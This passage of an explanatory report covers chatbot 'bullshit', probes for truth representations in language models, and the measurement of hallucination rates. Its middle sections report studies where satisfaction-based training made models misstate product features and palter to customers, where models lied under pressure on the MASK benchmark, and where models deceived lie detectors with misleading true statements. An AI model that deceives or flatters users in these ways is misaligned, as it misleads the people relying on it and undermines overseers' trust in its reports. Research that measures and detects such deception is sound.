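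Both accounts challenge the second case in Hicks and colleagues' argument, where they infer what ChatGPT is for from how it generates text. A clock's mechanism only turns gears, but its function is to tell the time. If chatbots still exist partly because their answers inform people, as Williams and Bayne hold, then on Wright's account informing people is one of their functions. Hicks and colleagues could reply that chatbots also still exist because they sound convincing. If so, chatbots have both functions, and it no longer follows that their design is indifferent to truth.

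The pragmatic part concerns education. Hicks told Times Higher Education he hoped the paper's terminology might discourage students from using the technology. Routledge presents evidence that such rhetoric is counterproductive, partly because it undermines strategies for reducing the harm that AI does in universities. In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, he calls for concepts that target specific kinds of bad output or use, "not blanket moral judgements". If he is right, teachers have a reason to avoid the word "bullshit", but the word could still be accurate.

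### Chatbot apologies

Chatbots also produce sentences that are not meant to be true or false. In October 2024, a user told Microsoft's Copilot that an earlier answer had been wrong and had cost the user $130. Copilot replied that it was "really sorry to hear that" before the user had said what the question was. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz point out in *Chatbot apologies* that Frankfurt's definition doesn't fit this case. An apology can be insincere, but it can't be inaccurate, so it makes no sense to complain that someone is indifferent to whether her apology is true.

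Magnus and colleagues still think such apologies are bullshit in an informal sense, and compare them to a bank's recorded apology for keeping callers on hold. In a full apology, a person accepts responsibility, regrets what she did and commits to doing better. Magnus and colleagues argue that a chatbot couldn't do this even if it could make assertions, because apologising requires attitudes about oneself and the standing of a moral agent.

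They also argue that Mallory's theory of make-believe doesn't extend to apologies. A user who pretends that a chatbot is telling her when a shop closes can learn the closing time, but pretending that it is sorry teaches her only about an imaginary character. This weakens the suggestion that Alexa's promise to be more careful, in Löhr's example, is part of a useful game, because the user learns nothing by playing along.

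Magnus and colleagues suggest broadening Frankfurt's notion to cover indifference to whether an apology succeeds, or else finding a new term. They observe that chatbots tend to apologise whenever a user complains, justifiably or not. If a chatbot apologised more profusely for worse mistakes, and not at all when it hadn't made one, its apologies would at least carry information. A system without any aims can be indifferent in the sense that its output, like a stopped clock's reading, doesn't vary with the facts.

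### Training for correctness and training for approval

Whether post-training removes this kind of indifference depends on which answers developers reward. If they reward answers that match known facts, the facts affect which outputs become more likely. The model may still not care about anything, but its correct answers will be less coincidental.

Developers also train models on human feedback. People compare replies and say which they prefer, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer adjusts the original model so that its replies get high scores from the second. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that this builds indifference into the system, because the training rewards satisfaction and "truth carries no gradient", meaning that making an answer truer doesn't in itself raise its score.

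This goes too far, because a rater who notices a wrong date will presumably prefer a reply with the right one. But raters can reward the truth only when they recognise it. When they don't, a confident made-up answer may score better than admitting ignorance, as it does in tests that reward guessing.

### The Bullshit Index

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure how this kind of training changes a model. They avoid the dispute about aims by speaking of a system's "effective intent", the outcomes it prioritises, and its "effective belief", the way it internally represents reality. Their Bullshit Index measures how far a model's claims depend on its beliefs. For each statement they record p, the probability the model gives to its being true, and y, which is 1 if the model claims the statement is true and 0 if it claims it is false. The index is then

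BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the average belief in the statements the model claims are true, μ₀ is the average for those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claims are true. The quantity r is a correlation. An index near 0 means the claims follow the beliefs closely, and an index near 1 means they are almost unrelated.

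Suppose a customer asks whether each of four televisions has an OLED screen, and the assistant's degrees of belief that they do are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Assistant | TV 1 (0.9) | TV 2 (0.8) | TV 3 (0.2) | TV 4 (0.1) | r | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | yes | yes | no | no | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Lying | no | no | yes | yes | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| Indifferent | yes | no | yes | no | 0.14 | 0.86 |

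For the indifferent assistant, the average belief is 0.55 where it answers "yes" and 0.45 where it answers "no". The standard deviation is about 0.354 and q is 0.5, so r is (0.1 / 0.354) × 0.5, or about 0.14. The liar's r differs from the candid assistant's only in sign, so both get the same low index. This fits Frankfurt's view, because a liar's claims also depend on what he believes.

The example also shows limits of the index. If we halve all four beliefs, the candid assistant's index doesn't change, even though it now answers "yes" about two televisions that it thinks probably don't have OLED screens. The index is undefined for an assistant that always answers "yes", like the second car dealer, because there are no "no" answers to average.

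Liang and colleagues tested two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, as the assistant in a simulated shop. The assistant had information about three products, while the customer could see only their prices. The customer asked for a particular feature, and the researchers varied whether the assistant's information listed the cheapest product as having that feature, listed it as lacking the feature, or did not specify either way. Another language model classified what the assistant had claimed. The researchers compared the models before and after training on human feedback that rewarded immediate user satisfaction.

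The effect was large. These are the results for Llama-3-8b:

| The assistant's information | Claimed the feature was present, before | Claimed the feature was present, after |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues found that the model's beliefs had not deteriorated in the same way, and described the model as "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than confused about it. In one example, a customer wanted an OLED television. Before the training, Llama-2-7b replied that the panel type of two of the sets was not specified. Afterwards, it replied that those two could deliver "superior picture quality with deeper blacks".

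Liang and colleagues also looked for particular kinds of bullshit, including paltering (using true statements to mislead). Paltering increased by 57.8% in the shop, and it became nearly twice as damaging to customers' decisions. In two other sets of scenarios, each kind of bullshit increased by 10% or less. These categories are hard to apply. Human judges agreed with one another only slightly more than chance, although the language model that did the labelling matched the human majority 70% to 90% of the time.

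These results support the complaint in *The Polite Liar* about training for satisfaction, but count against the claim that models are always indifferent to truth. Before this training, Llama-3-8b's claims followed its information fairly well, with an association of 0.575 on a scale from 0 to 1. The training reduced the association to 0.269. The experiment didn't test training for correctness, which could have the opposite effect.

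Liang and colleagues also report an index of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o. These high values are poor evidence that the models are indifferent to truth, because the test used only scenarios in which the product had a known flaw. A perfectly honest assistant would believe in the flaw and disclose it every time, so neither its beliefs nor its statements would vary, and there would be no correlation to measure.

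The index also depends on how belief is measured. Liang and colleagues give the model a multiple-choice question and treat the probability of the first token of its answer as its degree of belief. They have to assume that this number reflects a state the model also has when it is talking to a customer. Someone who thinks models have no beliefs can describe the same result as a growing mismatch between the model's multiple-choice answers and what it tells customers. That mismatch would still matter to customers, but it wouldn't show that the model was disregarding something it believed.

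*Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which versions of Gemma, GPT-OSS and Qwen were given multiple-choice questions and told to tell the truth, to lie or to bullshit. When told to tell the truth, the models chose the correct answer at least 99.9% of the time. They generally wrote the least reasoning in this condition and the most when told to lie or to bullshit.

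If bullshitting were what models do when nothing makes them attend to the truth, we might expect it to take the least reasoning. But the instruction to bullshit is odd, and the three models followed it in different ways, so some of the extra reasoning may have gone into working out what it meant. The models also knew nearly all the answers, so the experiment is weak evidence about cases like PGGB, where a model answers without knowing the answer and without being told to bullshit.

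## Whether models hold anything like beliefs

Honesty and lying both depend on what a speaker believes, and even Frankfurt's second car dealer could have let a belief about the gearbox guide what he said. If a chatbot has nothing like beliefs, its false answers can be neither lies nor honest mistakes, and the Bullshit Index has no beliefs to compare with the chatbot's claims.

### Whether prediction leaves room for belief

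*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) quotes the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who argues that a bare language model can't literally know things, since predicting sequences of words is basically all it does. He accepts that a model contains knowledge in the sense that an encyclopedia does. But someone who said that Wikipedia "knew" that Burundi was south of Rwanda would be using a figure of speech.

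Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it. An investor may care only about profit, but she still needs beliefs about the companies she invests in. Keeping track of what is true might likewise help a model predict text. They don't conclude that models have beliefs, since in some environments an organism gains nothing from forming them. They think the question is largely empirical.

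Some evidence suggests how tracking truth could help a model predict text. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, point out that text containing "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to call this a misconception next, while text containing the true version is more likely to move on to other planets. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* describes a small artificial setting in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones. Networks trained on this text quickly memorised individual facts, then more slowly learned to separate true statements from false ones, which improved their predictions.

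### Building a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, in this case truth, off a model's internal activity. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Researchers collect short statements that they can confidently label true or false, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba".
2. They run each statement through the model and record the vector for its last word at a chosen layer. Information in these networks flows only from earlier words to later ones, so this vector can reflect the whole sentence.
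3. They train the probe to predict the labels from the vectors. The probe never receives the sentences themselves.
4. They test it on new statements, preferably about a different subject.

The simplest kind of probe computes

p = σ(θ · x + b)

where x is the vector, θ is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. We can picture θ as a direction in space, with true statements lying further along it than false ones.

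Azaria and Mitchell used a slightly more complicated probe and 6,084 statements on six subjects, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained the probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, so that it couldn't succeed just by learning facts about the subject it was tested on. The best probe classified between 71% and 83% of the statements correctly on average, depending on the model. The 71% was for OPT-6.7b, a model from Facebook. When they gave that model a few labelled examples and asked it to label the next statement, it was right about 54% of the time, little better than guessing. The network's activity therefore contained information that its answers didn't reflect.

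Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had found a way to train a probe without labels. They relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For each question, they answered both "Yes" and "No", and trained the probe to minimise

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises failing to favour one answer over the other. A probe that gives the two answers 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.01, one that gives both 0.5 scores 0.25, and one that gives both 0.9 scores 1.45. The formula doesn't use any information about which answer is correct.

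Across five models, this method answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own adjusted answers. Burns and colleagues also tried to make the models imitate mistakes by placing a series of wrongly answered questions before each new one. Most models didn't, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy on it stayed high, at 83.8%. UnifiedQA therefore seems to have contained the right answers to some questions it got wrong.

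### The word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann tested both methods on LLaMA 30b, using simple negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes of Azaria and Mitchell's kind classified about 82% of ordinary scientific statements correctly but only 37% to 41% of the negated ones, where guessing would have given about 50%. A probe that gave each negated sentence the same label as the original would have scored about 18%, so the word "not" seems to have had only some effect on these probes. Adding negated sentences about companies to the training data raised the score to between 53% and 60%.

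The method of Burns and colleagues did no better, with accuracy between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, the probe had satisfied the formula by learning to detect negation. It gave ordinary sentences an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04.

Levinstein and Herrmann think there is a more basic problem than a shortage of negated examples. Researchers can train and test probes only on statements whose truth is beyond dispute, and among these statements many other properties coincide with truth. A probe might detect whether a sentence is commonly believed, easy to check online or acceptable to the scientific community. It would then score well in testing but mislead us on disputed questions, where we most want to know what a model thinks.

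### Making a model treat falsehoods as true

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) responded to some of these problems with cleaner data. They used simple statements about cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, along with negated versions of the first two kinds. They also checked whether probes were only detecting probable text. After "The city of Paris is not in", their largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, gave "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. Probes trained to detect probable text did worse than chance on datasets of sentences like this one. But in the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers correctly classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish words.

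They then altered the models' activity directly. Using the city statements, they subtracted the average vector for false statements from the average for true ones. They showed a model two translations labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", then an unlabelled one, such as a false claim about what a Spanish word means. As the model processed the unlabelled statement, they added the difference to its activity and measured how much more probable "TRUE" became relative to "FALSE".

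They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means that nothing changed and 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labelled true ones. Suppose the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" is normally 0.8 for true statements and −0.8 for false ones, and the change raises the figure for false statements to 0.5. The effect is then (0.5 + 0.8) / (0.8 + 0.8), or about 0.81, which is the effect they found in LLaMA-2-70B. Subtracting the same vector from true statements, to make the model treat them as false, had an effect of 0.95.

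This is much better evidence than accurate classification, because it shows that the direction affects the model's output. But a direction calculated from probable and improbable text also had effects of 0.68 and 0.27, so plausibility may explain part of the result. Marks and Tegmark note that truth and probability coincide very closely in the Spanish dataset, and that their experiments can't distinguish truth from being commonly believed or being verifiable.

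### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out what an internal state would have to be like for it to be useful to call it a belief. They propose four criteria, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the state is mostly right about things that the model should be in a position to know.
- Coherence: it respects logic and doesn't change when someone rephrases the same claim.
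- Uniformity: it works in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, in working out what to output.

Models do fairly well on accuracy, at least for the simple facts that researchers have tested. This criterion requires that true beliefs explain some of the model's success, but it allows for false ones. Similarly, someone interpreting a foreign language starts by assuming that its speakers are right about whether it is raining.

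Coherence is more doubtful. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that when other sentences were placed before a statement, probes generally responded to this context, as they should, but that context with no bearing on the statement's truth often changed their outputs too. A person who became less sure that Paris is in France after an irrelevant remark would seem not to believe it firmly. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) tests firmness in another way, by relabeling statements that are neither true nor false as true and counting how many true statements are then no longer classed as true. It links stability to familiarity.

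The evidence on uniformity is mixed. The transfer from numbers to Spanish words is impressive, but Marks and Tegmark also found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities could be quite different for ordinary and negated statements. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports a similar problem in the base versions of two newer models, OLMo 2 and Apertus. A probe trained on simple statements tended to get negated ones backwards. It seems to have detected whether the city and the country belong together, whether or not the sentence was negated.

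The same experiments provide some of the best evidence about whether models use the information that probes find. When researchers trained a probe on the negated statements themselves, it identified the true ones perfectly, so the information was present in the base models. But those models answered "False" to almost everything. After supervised fine-tuning, a form of post-training on example replies, both models' answers improved, while the probes remained as accurate as before. Post-training seems to have connected existing information to the models' answers. The base models may have been using the information for something else, since nobody had yet trained them to answer questions.

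Levinstein and Herrmann give an example of why use matters. A woman forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and reversing his answers. Her accurate forecasts come entirely from him, but they are not his beliefs, because he invests according to his own predictions. Similarly, a probe could extract accurate judgements from a model that doesn't use them.

Marks and Tegmark's intervention partly answers this worry, and *Truth-value judgment in language models* adds that moving a premise along such a direction can also move the conclusion that depends on it. But a belief should affect more than whether someone says "true" when asked. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine altering a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" and then asking it what to take out in the rain. If it recommended a newspaper instead of an umbrella, this would be evidence that the representation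 was working as a belief. They acknowledge that such tests are hard to devise, because we know little about how a model combines its information to produce an answer.

### Recalling and guessing

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that these internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether its output is true. For example, a model that has learned to associate Barack Obama with Chicago can use this association to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" correctly, but also to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" falsely with "Chicago". By contrast, a model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston may output "Portland" as her birthplace without recalling anything about her.

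To separate these cases, they blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They counted a wrong answer as associated with the name if blocking changed the predictions more than it did on average for correct answers. By this test, Llama 3 8B made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Associated errors made up a larger share of the mistakes when the subject was well known.

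Existing detectors scored 0.86 to 0.93 on the unassociated errors, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.48 to 0.69 on the associated ones. Cheang and colleagues then trained the model to refuse instead of giving wrong answers. It learned to refuse in 82% of the unassociated cases but only 33% of the associated ones.

They present this as evidence that models don't internally represent truth, but it is weaker evidence that models lack beliefs. Someone who sincerely believes that Obama was born in Chicago is in much the same state of mind as someone who correctly believes he was born in Honolulu, and we shouldn't expect a brain scan to reveal the mistake. The associated errors may likewise be false beliefs. To find out, we would need to know whether the model also treats Chicago as Obama's birthplace when it answers other questions, such as which presidents were born in Illinois.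 If those answers conflicted with a Chicago birthplace, the model would have only an association between two names, rather than anything as definite as a belief.

### What models answer under pressure

Another approach compares a model's answers without examining its internal activity. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing pushes it towards a falsehood, provided that it answers related questions consistently. They then check whether pressure makes it state something else.

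Their test has 1,500 examples. One proposition concerns the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The researchers ask the model about each proposition three times in a neutral way. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, they also ask two indirect questions. Separately, they give the model a task, such as drafting a press statement or a grant proposal, in which telling the truth conflicts with another aim. Another language model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares the claims. If the model evades the question or has no consistent belief, its reply doesn't count as a lie. To check the automated procedure, the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched its results 86.4% of the time.

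| Model | Lied | Lied at least once in ten attempts | Neutral answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% | 67.4% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 63.0% | 78.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 42.1% | 82.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 21.5% | 38.2% | 33.6% |

These scores date from March 2025, and developers have since replaced all of these models with much more capable ones, but the general pattern may last longer. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to give more correct neutral answers (a correlation of 0.87) but to have lower honesty scores (−0.60). This is partly because small models often have no consistent belief to contradict, which also helps to explain Llama 2's low rate of lying. The negative correlation weakened but didn't disappear when Ren and colleagues excluded the cases without a belief.

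Ignorance can't easily explain the large difference between neutral and pressured answers, but it is less clear that the models are lying. Ren and colleagues define lying as involving an intention that someone accept the falsehood, but they build this intention into the scenarios and don't test for it. Some tasks require a model to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, or to write disinformation. A model that complies may do harm, but it resembles a ghostwriter more than someone lying to the person they are talking to. The examples in which a model misleads its own user are better evidence of lying.

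Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o afterwards, in a way meant to remove the pressure, whether it had lied. Its replies matched their classification in 83.6% of the cases where it had been clearly honest or dishonest. This supports their classification, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o can observe its own beliefs. It could have reread its earlier reply and compared it with the answer it would now give, as another model could do. Levinstein and Herrmann similarly doubt that a model examines its internal state when someone asks what it believes, since it only needs to produce the sort of answer its training favours.

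### Detecting lies

If probes find beliefs, they should be able to detect a model that states the opposite of what it believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested this on 13 models with hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. Cooney verified these beliefs in the models' written reasoning and checked that they carried over to new tasks. The detectors included two probes, a classifier that used the probabilities of the model's words, and another language model that read the reasoning.

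When Cooney prompted ordinary models to lie, all the detectors worked better on more capable models. On the 13 specially trained models, the probes and the probability-based classifier did much worse. Only the detector that read the models' reasoning remained strong, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible in the reasoning. The probes may have done better on prompted lies because an instruction to lie leaves its own traces, which a probe can detect without detecting any belief. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

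Even a perfect detector of disbelief would miss deception by speakers who believe what they say. Mary believed what she told John about Valentino's illness, although she was hiding her date with Valentino. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models can reliably deceive with misleading statements that aren't false. A probe that correctly classified such a statement as true would not flag the deception.

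### Beliefs, partial beliefs or statistics

Ren and colleagues see growing evidence that models hold beliefs in a meaningful sense. They cite research by Meng and colleagues in which a model that had encoded a fact, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, used it consistently across different prompts. Ren and colleagues also found that larger models passed their consistency checks more often. If having a belief consists in being disposed to act and speak in certain ways, this may be enough to say that models have beliefs. That view doesn't require a single direction in the network to represent truth, since people successfully attributed beliefs to one another for thousands of years without knowing anything about neurons.

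Others can accept the same findings and say that models have something partway to belief, much as Williams and Bayne think that chatbots do something partway to asserting. A child who knows that seven eights are fifty-six but hesitates over eight sevens has partly grasped something. A model that represents truth well for plain statements and badly for negated ones may be in a similar position. Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria make this idea more precise, because we can use them to say where a state falls short. Herrmann and Levinstein also think that describing a model as having beliefs would not be very useful if none of its states met the criteria reasonably well.

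A sceptic can say instead that models have only learned which sentences people tend to treat as true. The experiments with negated statements count against the simplest version of this view, that probes only detect probable text. The possibility that probes detect what is commonly believed is harder to rule out. If a probe classifies "Sugar makes children hyperactive" as true, it may be detecting a popular opinion, or the model itself may hold this false belief.

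An anthropologist can know everything a village believes about witches without believing any of it, and we can tell because she isn't afraid to walk home at night. If the belief is that sugar makes children hyperactive, the equivalent test for a model would be whether it advises parents to limit the cake at a birthday party, and whether changing its internal representation of that claim changes the advice. Published interventions have mostly tested whether models label a statement true or false, which someone only reporting popular opinion could also do.

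Marks, Lindsey and Olah distinguish between a network and the Assistant character it writes, which raises the question of which one would hold a belief. A probe examines the network, while the neutral questions in MASK show what the Assistant answers. The two can differ, just as an author can know that her detective has accused the wrong man when the detective doesn't. If a probe and a chatbot's answers disagree, the chatbot may be lying, or the network may be representing a character who is mistaken.

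On any of these readings, the invented meanings of PGGB don't look much like honest mistakes. They are more like the answer "Portland" than the answer "Chicago", because the models had probably learned little or nothing about PGGB. If so, the models were guessing and may have had no belief for their answers to express or contradict.

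## How factual errors are counted

Researchers can mark an invented meaning of PGGB as wrong without knowing whether the model believed it. But they have to decide what to count, and that choice greatly affects the error rate they report. Hallucination rates published in 2025 for versions of GPT-5 ranged from 1.4% to 81%.

The lowest figure, reported in TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did*, came from Vectara, a company that checks models' summaries against the source documents. OpenAI found mistakes in 4.5% of the factual claims GPT-5 made when answering prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations, and reported an error rate of 40% on a set of hard trivia questions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) arrived at 81% in *AA-Omniscience* by leaving out every question the model got right. These figures are percentages of different things, so they don't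 contradict one another.

### Closed-book questions

A closed-book question is one that a model must answer from what it learned in training, without search or documents. The trivia questions came from SimpleQA, a collection of 4,326 closed-book questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. One asks who received the IEEE's Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. (It was Michio Sugeno.)

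Wei and colleagues wanted the answers to be easy to grade, so they required each question to have exactly one correct answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" didn't qualify, because "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" are both correct. The writer had to ask which city or which company. A second person then answered each question independently, and Wei and colleagues kept the question only if the two answers matched.

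AA-Omniscience has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, generates them from authoritative sources with a program that uses GPT-5. SimpleQA's grader marks each response correct, incorrect or not attempted, and AA-Omniscience adds a grade for partly correct answers. The answer to one question, on the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, is 24.8, so "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

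The people who build these tests choose hard questions on purpose. SimpleQA includes a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models was wrong. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes 2,104 closed-book questions on subjects that users care about, all with answers in Wikipedia, but these were also selected because they were difficult for a group of open-source models. Error rates on such tests are useful for comparing models, but they don't measure how often models get everyday questions wrong.

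SimpleQA doesn't tell us much about chatbots that can search the web. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cleaned up SimpleQA and cut it to 1,000 questions. The best model tested got 55.3% of these right without tools, but the paper reports nearly perfect scores when models could use tools.

### Four scores for the same answers

Suppose a model gives c correct answers, p partly correct ones and i incorrect ones, and abstains a times. Then:

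- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- Error rate = i / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- AA-Omniscience index = 100(c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

This report uses Jackson and colleagues' definition of the hallucination rate, but others use the term differently. In its GPT-5 documentation, OpenAI uses "hallucination rate" for both the share of all SimpleQA questions that a model answers wrongly, which this report calls the error rate, and the share of individual claims that contain an error.

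The differences matter even for two models that answer about the same number of questions correctly. The first three rows of this table are the SimpleQA results that OpenAI published for an older model, o4-mini, and a newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini. The other rows are calculated from these. SimpleQA has no grade for partly correct answers, so p is 0.

| Measure | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
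| Accuracy | 24% | 22% |
| Error rate | 75% | 26% |
| Abstentions | 1% | 52% |
| Correct, out of questions attempted | 24% | 46% |
| Hallucination rate | 99% | 33% |
| Index | −51 | −4 |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy, which would help it win a quiz, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers because it almost never abstained. The newer model is the better choice for someone who will act on the answers. A program that always abstained would have an index of 0 and beat both models. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this problem. In their first results, such a program would have come fourth out of 36 models.

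Wei and colleagues use an F-score, which averages a model's accuracy with the share of attempted questions it gets right. Models with similar F-scores can have very different error rates. GPT-4o scored 38.4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 35.0, but GPT-4o got 60.8% of the questions wrong and Claude 36.1%.

The hallucination rate is the easiest of these measures to misread. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current version of the test with an index of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. We can work out its other scores from these. The index is the accuracy minus the error rate, in percentage points, so the error rate is 79 − 67, or about 12%. The model failed to give a fully correct answer to 21% of the questions, so its hallucination rate is 12 / 21, or about 57%. (Both published figures are rounded, so the exact rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.)

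Fable 5.2 answered about one question in eight wrongly, but its hallucination rate was 57% because that rate leaves out the questions it answered correctly. Of the remaining responses, 57% were wrong answers, and the rest were partial answers or admissions that it didn't know.

Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of only 26% on the first version of the test. It failed to answer 84% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 26% of those, or about 22% of all questions, which is nearly twice Fable 5.2's rate. The difference is larger still among the questions that each model tried to answer. Ignoring partly correct answers, about 58% of Haiku's answers were wrong, compared with 13% of Fable's. This last measure matters most to a user deciding whether to believe a definite answer.

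The hallucination rate is useful because it measures what a model does when it lacks the right answer. But it is calculated on a different set of questions for each model, the ones that model failed to get right, and a strong model's set presumably contains harder questions on average. The rate can also rise while a model improves. Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than its predecessor on AA-Omniscience, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, even though its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

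### Checking an answer against a document

When a model summarises a contract or answers questions about court filings, researchers can check whether those documents support what it wrote. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, did this for a task a journalist might have. They collected 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM questions about them. One of the researchers then reviewed the 40 responses sentence by sentence.

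Twelve of the responses, or 30%, contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM, which gives citations for its answers. These percentages are rough because there were so few responses and only one person judged them, and Hagar and colleagues call their findings directional.

Few of the hallucinations were invented names or numbers. More often, a model described an article as "written for a general audience" when nothing in it indicated this, or stated a senator's opinion as fact. Such a sentence is unsupported but may well be true, since the article, for example, may really have been written for a general audience.

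A false summary can also pass this kind of test. If a history website wrongly dates the Treaty of Tordesillas to 1529, a chatbot's summary that repeats the date will pass. The test therefore measures faithfulness to a source, which matters a great deal to lawyers and journalists, but its results shouldn't be compared directly with SimpleQA scores.

Testers also have to decide how heavily to penalize an unsupported sentence. Artificial Analysis runs a test of legal work in which a document with a single material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This is harsh, but a judge might also respond harshly to an invented precedent in a brief.

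### Single claims and whole answers

Long answers contain many claims, some of which may be false. To test GPT-5 on questions that call for long answers, OpenAI had another of its models, o3, list all the relevant factual claims in each response. o3 then checked the claims in batches of ten, with access to the web, and marked each one true, false or unsure.

The measured error rate depends on how the grader splits sentences into claims. "Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas in 1529" could count as one false claim, or as a true claim that they signed the treaty and a false claim about the date. A model can also lower its error rate by padding an answer with well-known facts, because "Einstein was a physicist" counts as much as the date of his first paper. It helps to report the number of correct claims as well. In OpenAI's audit of ChatGPT-style conversations, gpt-5-thinking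 averaged 7.2 correct claims per response and o3 averaged 7.7, so gpt-5-thinking can't have achieved its much lower error rate mainly by writing less.

The share of claims that are wrong can look small when the share of answers containing an error is large. If each claim has a 3% chance of being false and the errors are independent, the chance that a 20-claim answer contains at least one is

1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46

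So 46% of the answers would contain an error. The figure would be 14% with 5 claims per answer and 78% with 50.

Real errors are not independent, though. A biography that confuses two people called John Taylor will probably get the birthplace, career and date of death wrong together. At the same error rate, clustered errors affect fewer answers than independent ones. If 3% of claims are wrong, a 20-claim answer contains 0.6 errors on average. If errors always came in groups of four, only 15% of answers would contain any.

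The TikTok experiment shows how much hallucinations can cluster. Hagar and colleagues classed five hallucinations, or 14% of the total, as alarming, so there were about 36 in all. If those 36 had been spread at random across the 40 responses, about 60% of the responses would have contained at least one, twice the actual share. Some of this clustering comes from differences between the three tools and between the questions.

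*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a more controlled test of 16 models. The researchers asked for the same facts either one at a time or together in a longer query. In the longer responses, a run of correct answers made the next answer more likely to be correct, and a run of wrong answers made it more likely to be wrong.

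They also found that a model can give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked only for that, but get it wrong when writing about his life. This makes it harder to use SimpleQA to predict how accurate a long answer will be. Wei and colleagues had left open whether models that are more accurate on short answers are also more accurate on long ones.

Longer answers can also obscure improvements in accuracy. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5's tendency to make more claims per response. The rate per claim is more useful to someone who wants one fact from a long answer, while the rate per response is more useful to someone who plans to publish the whole answer.

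### Auditing real conversations

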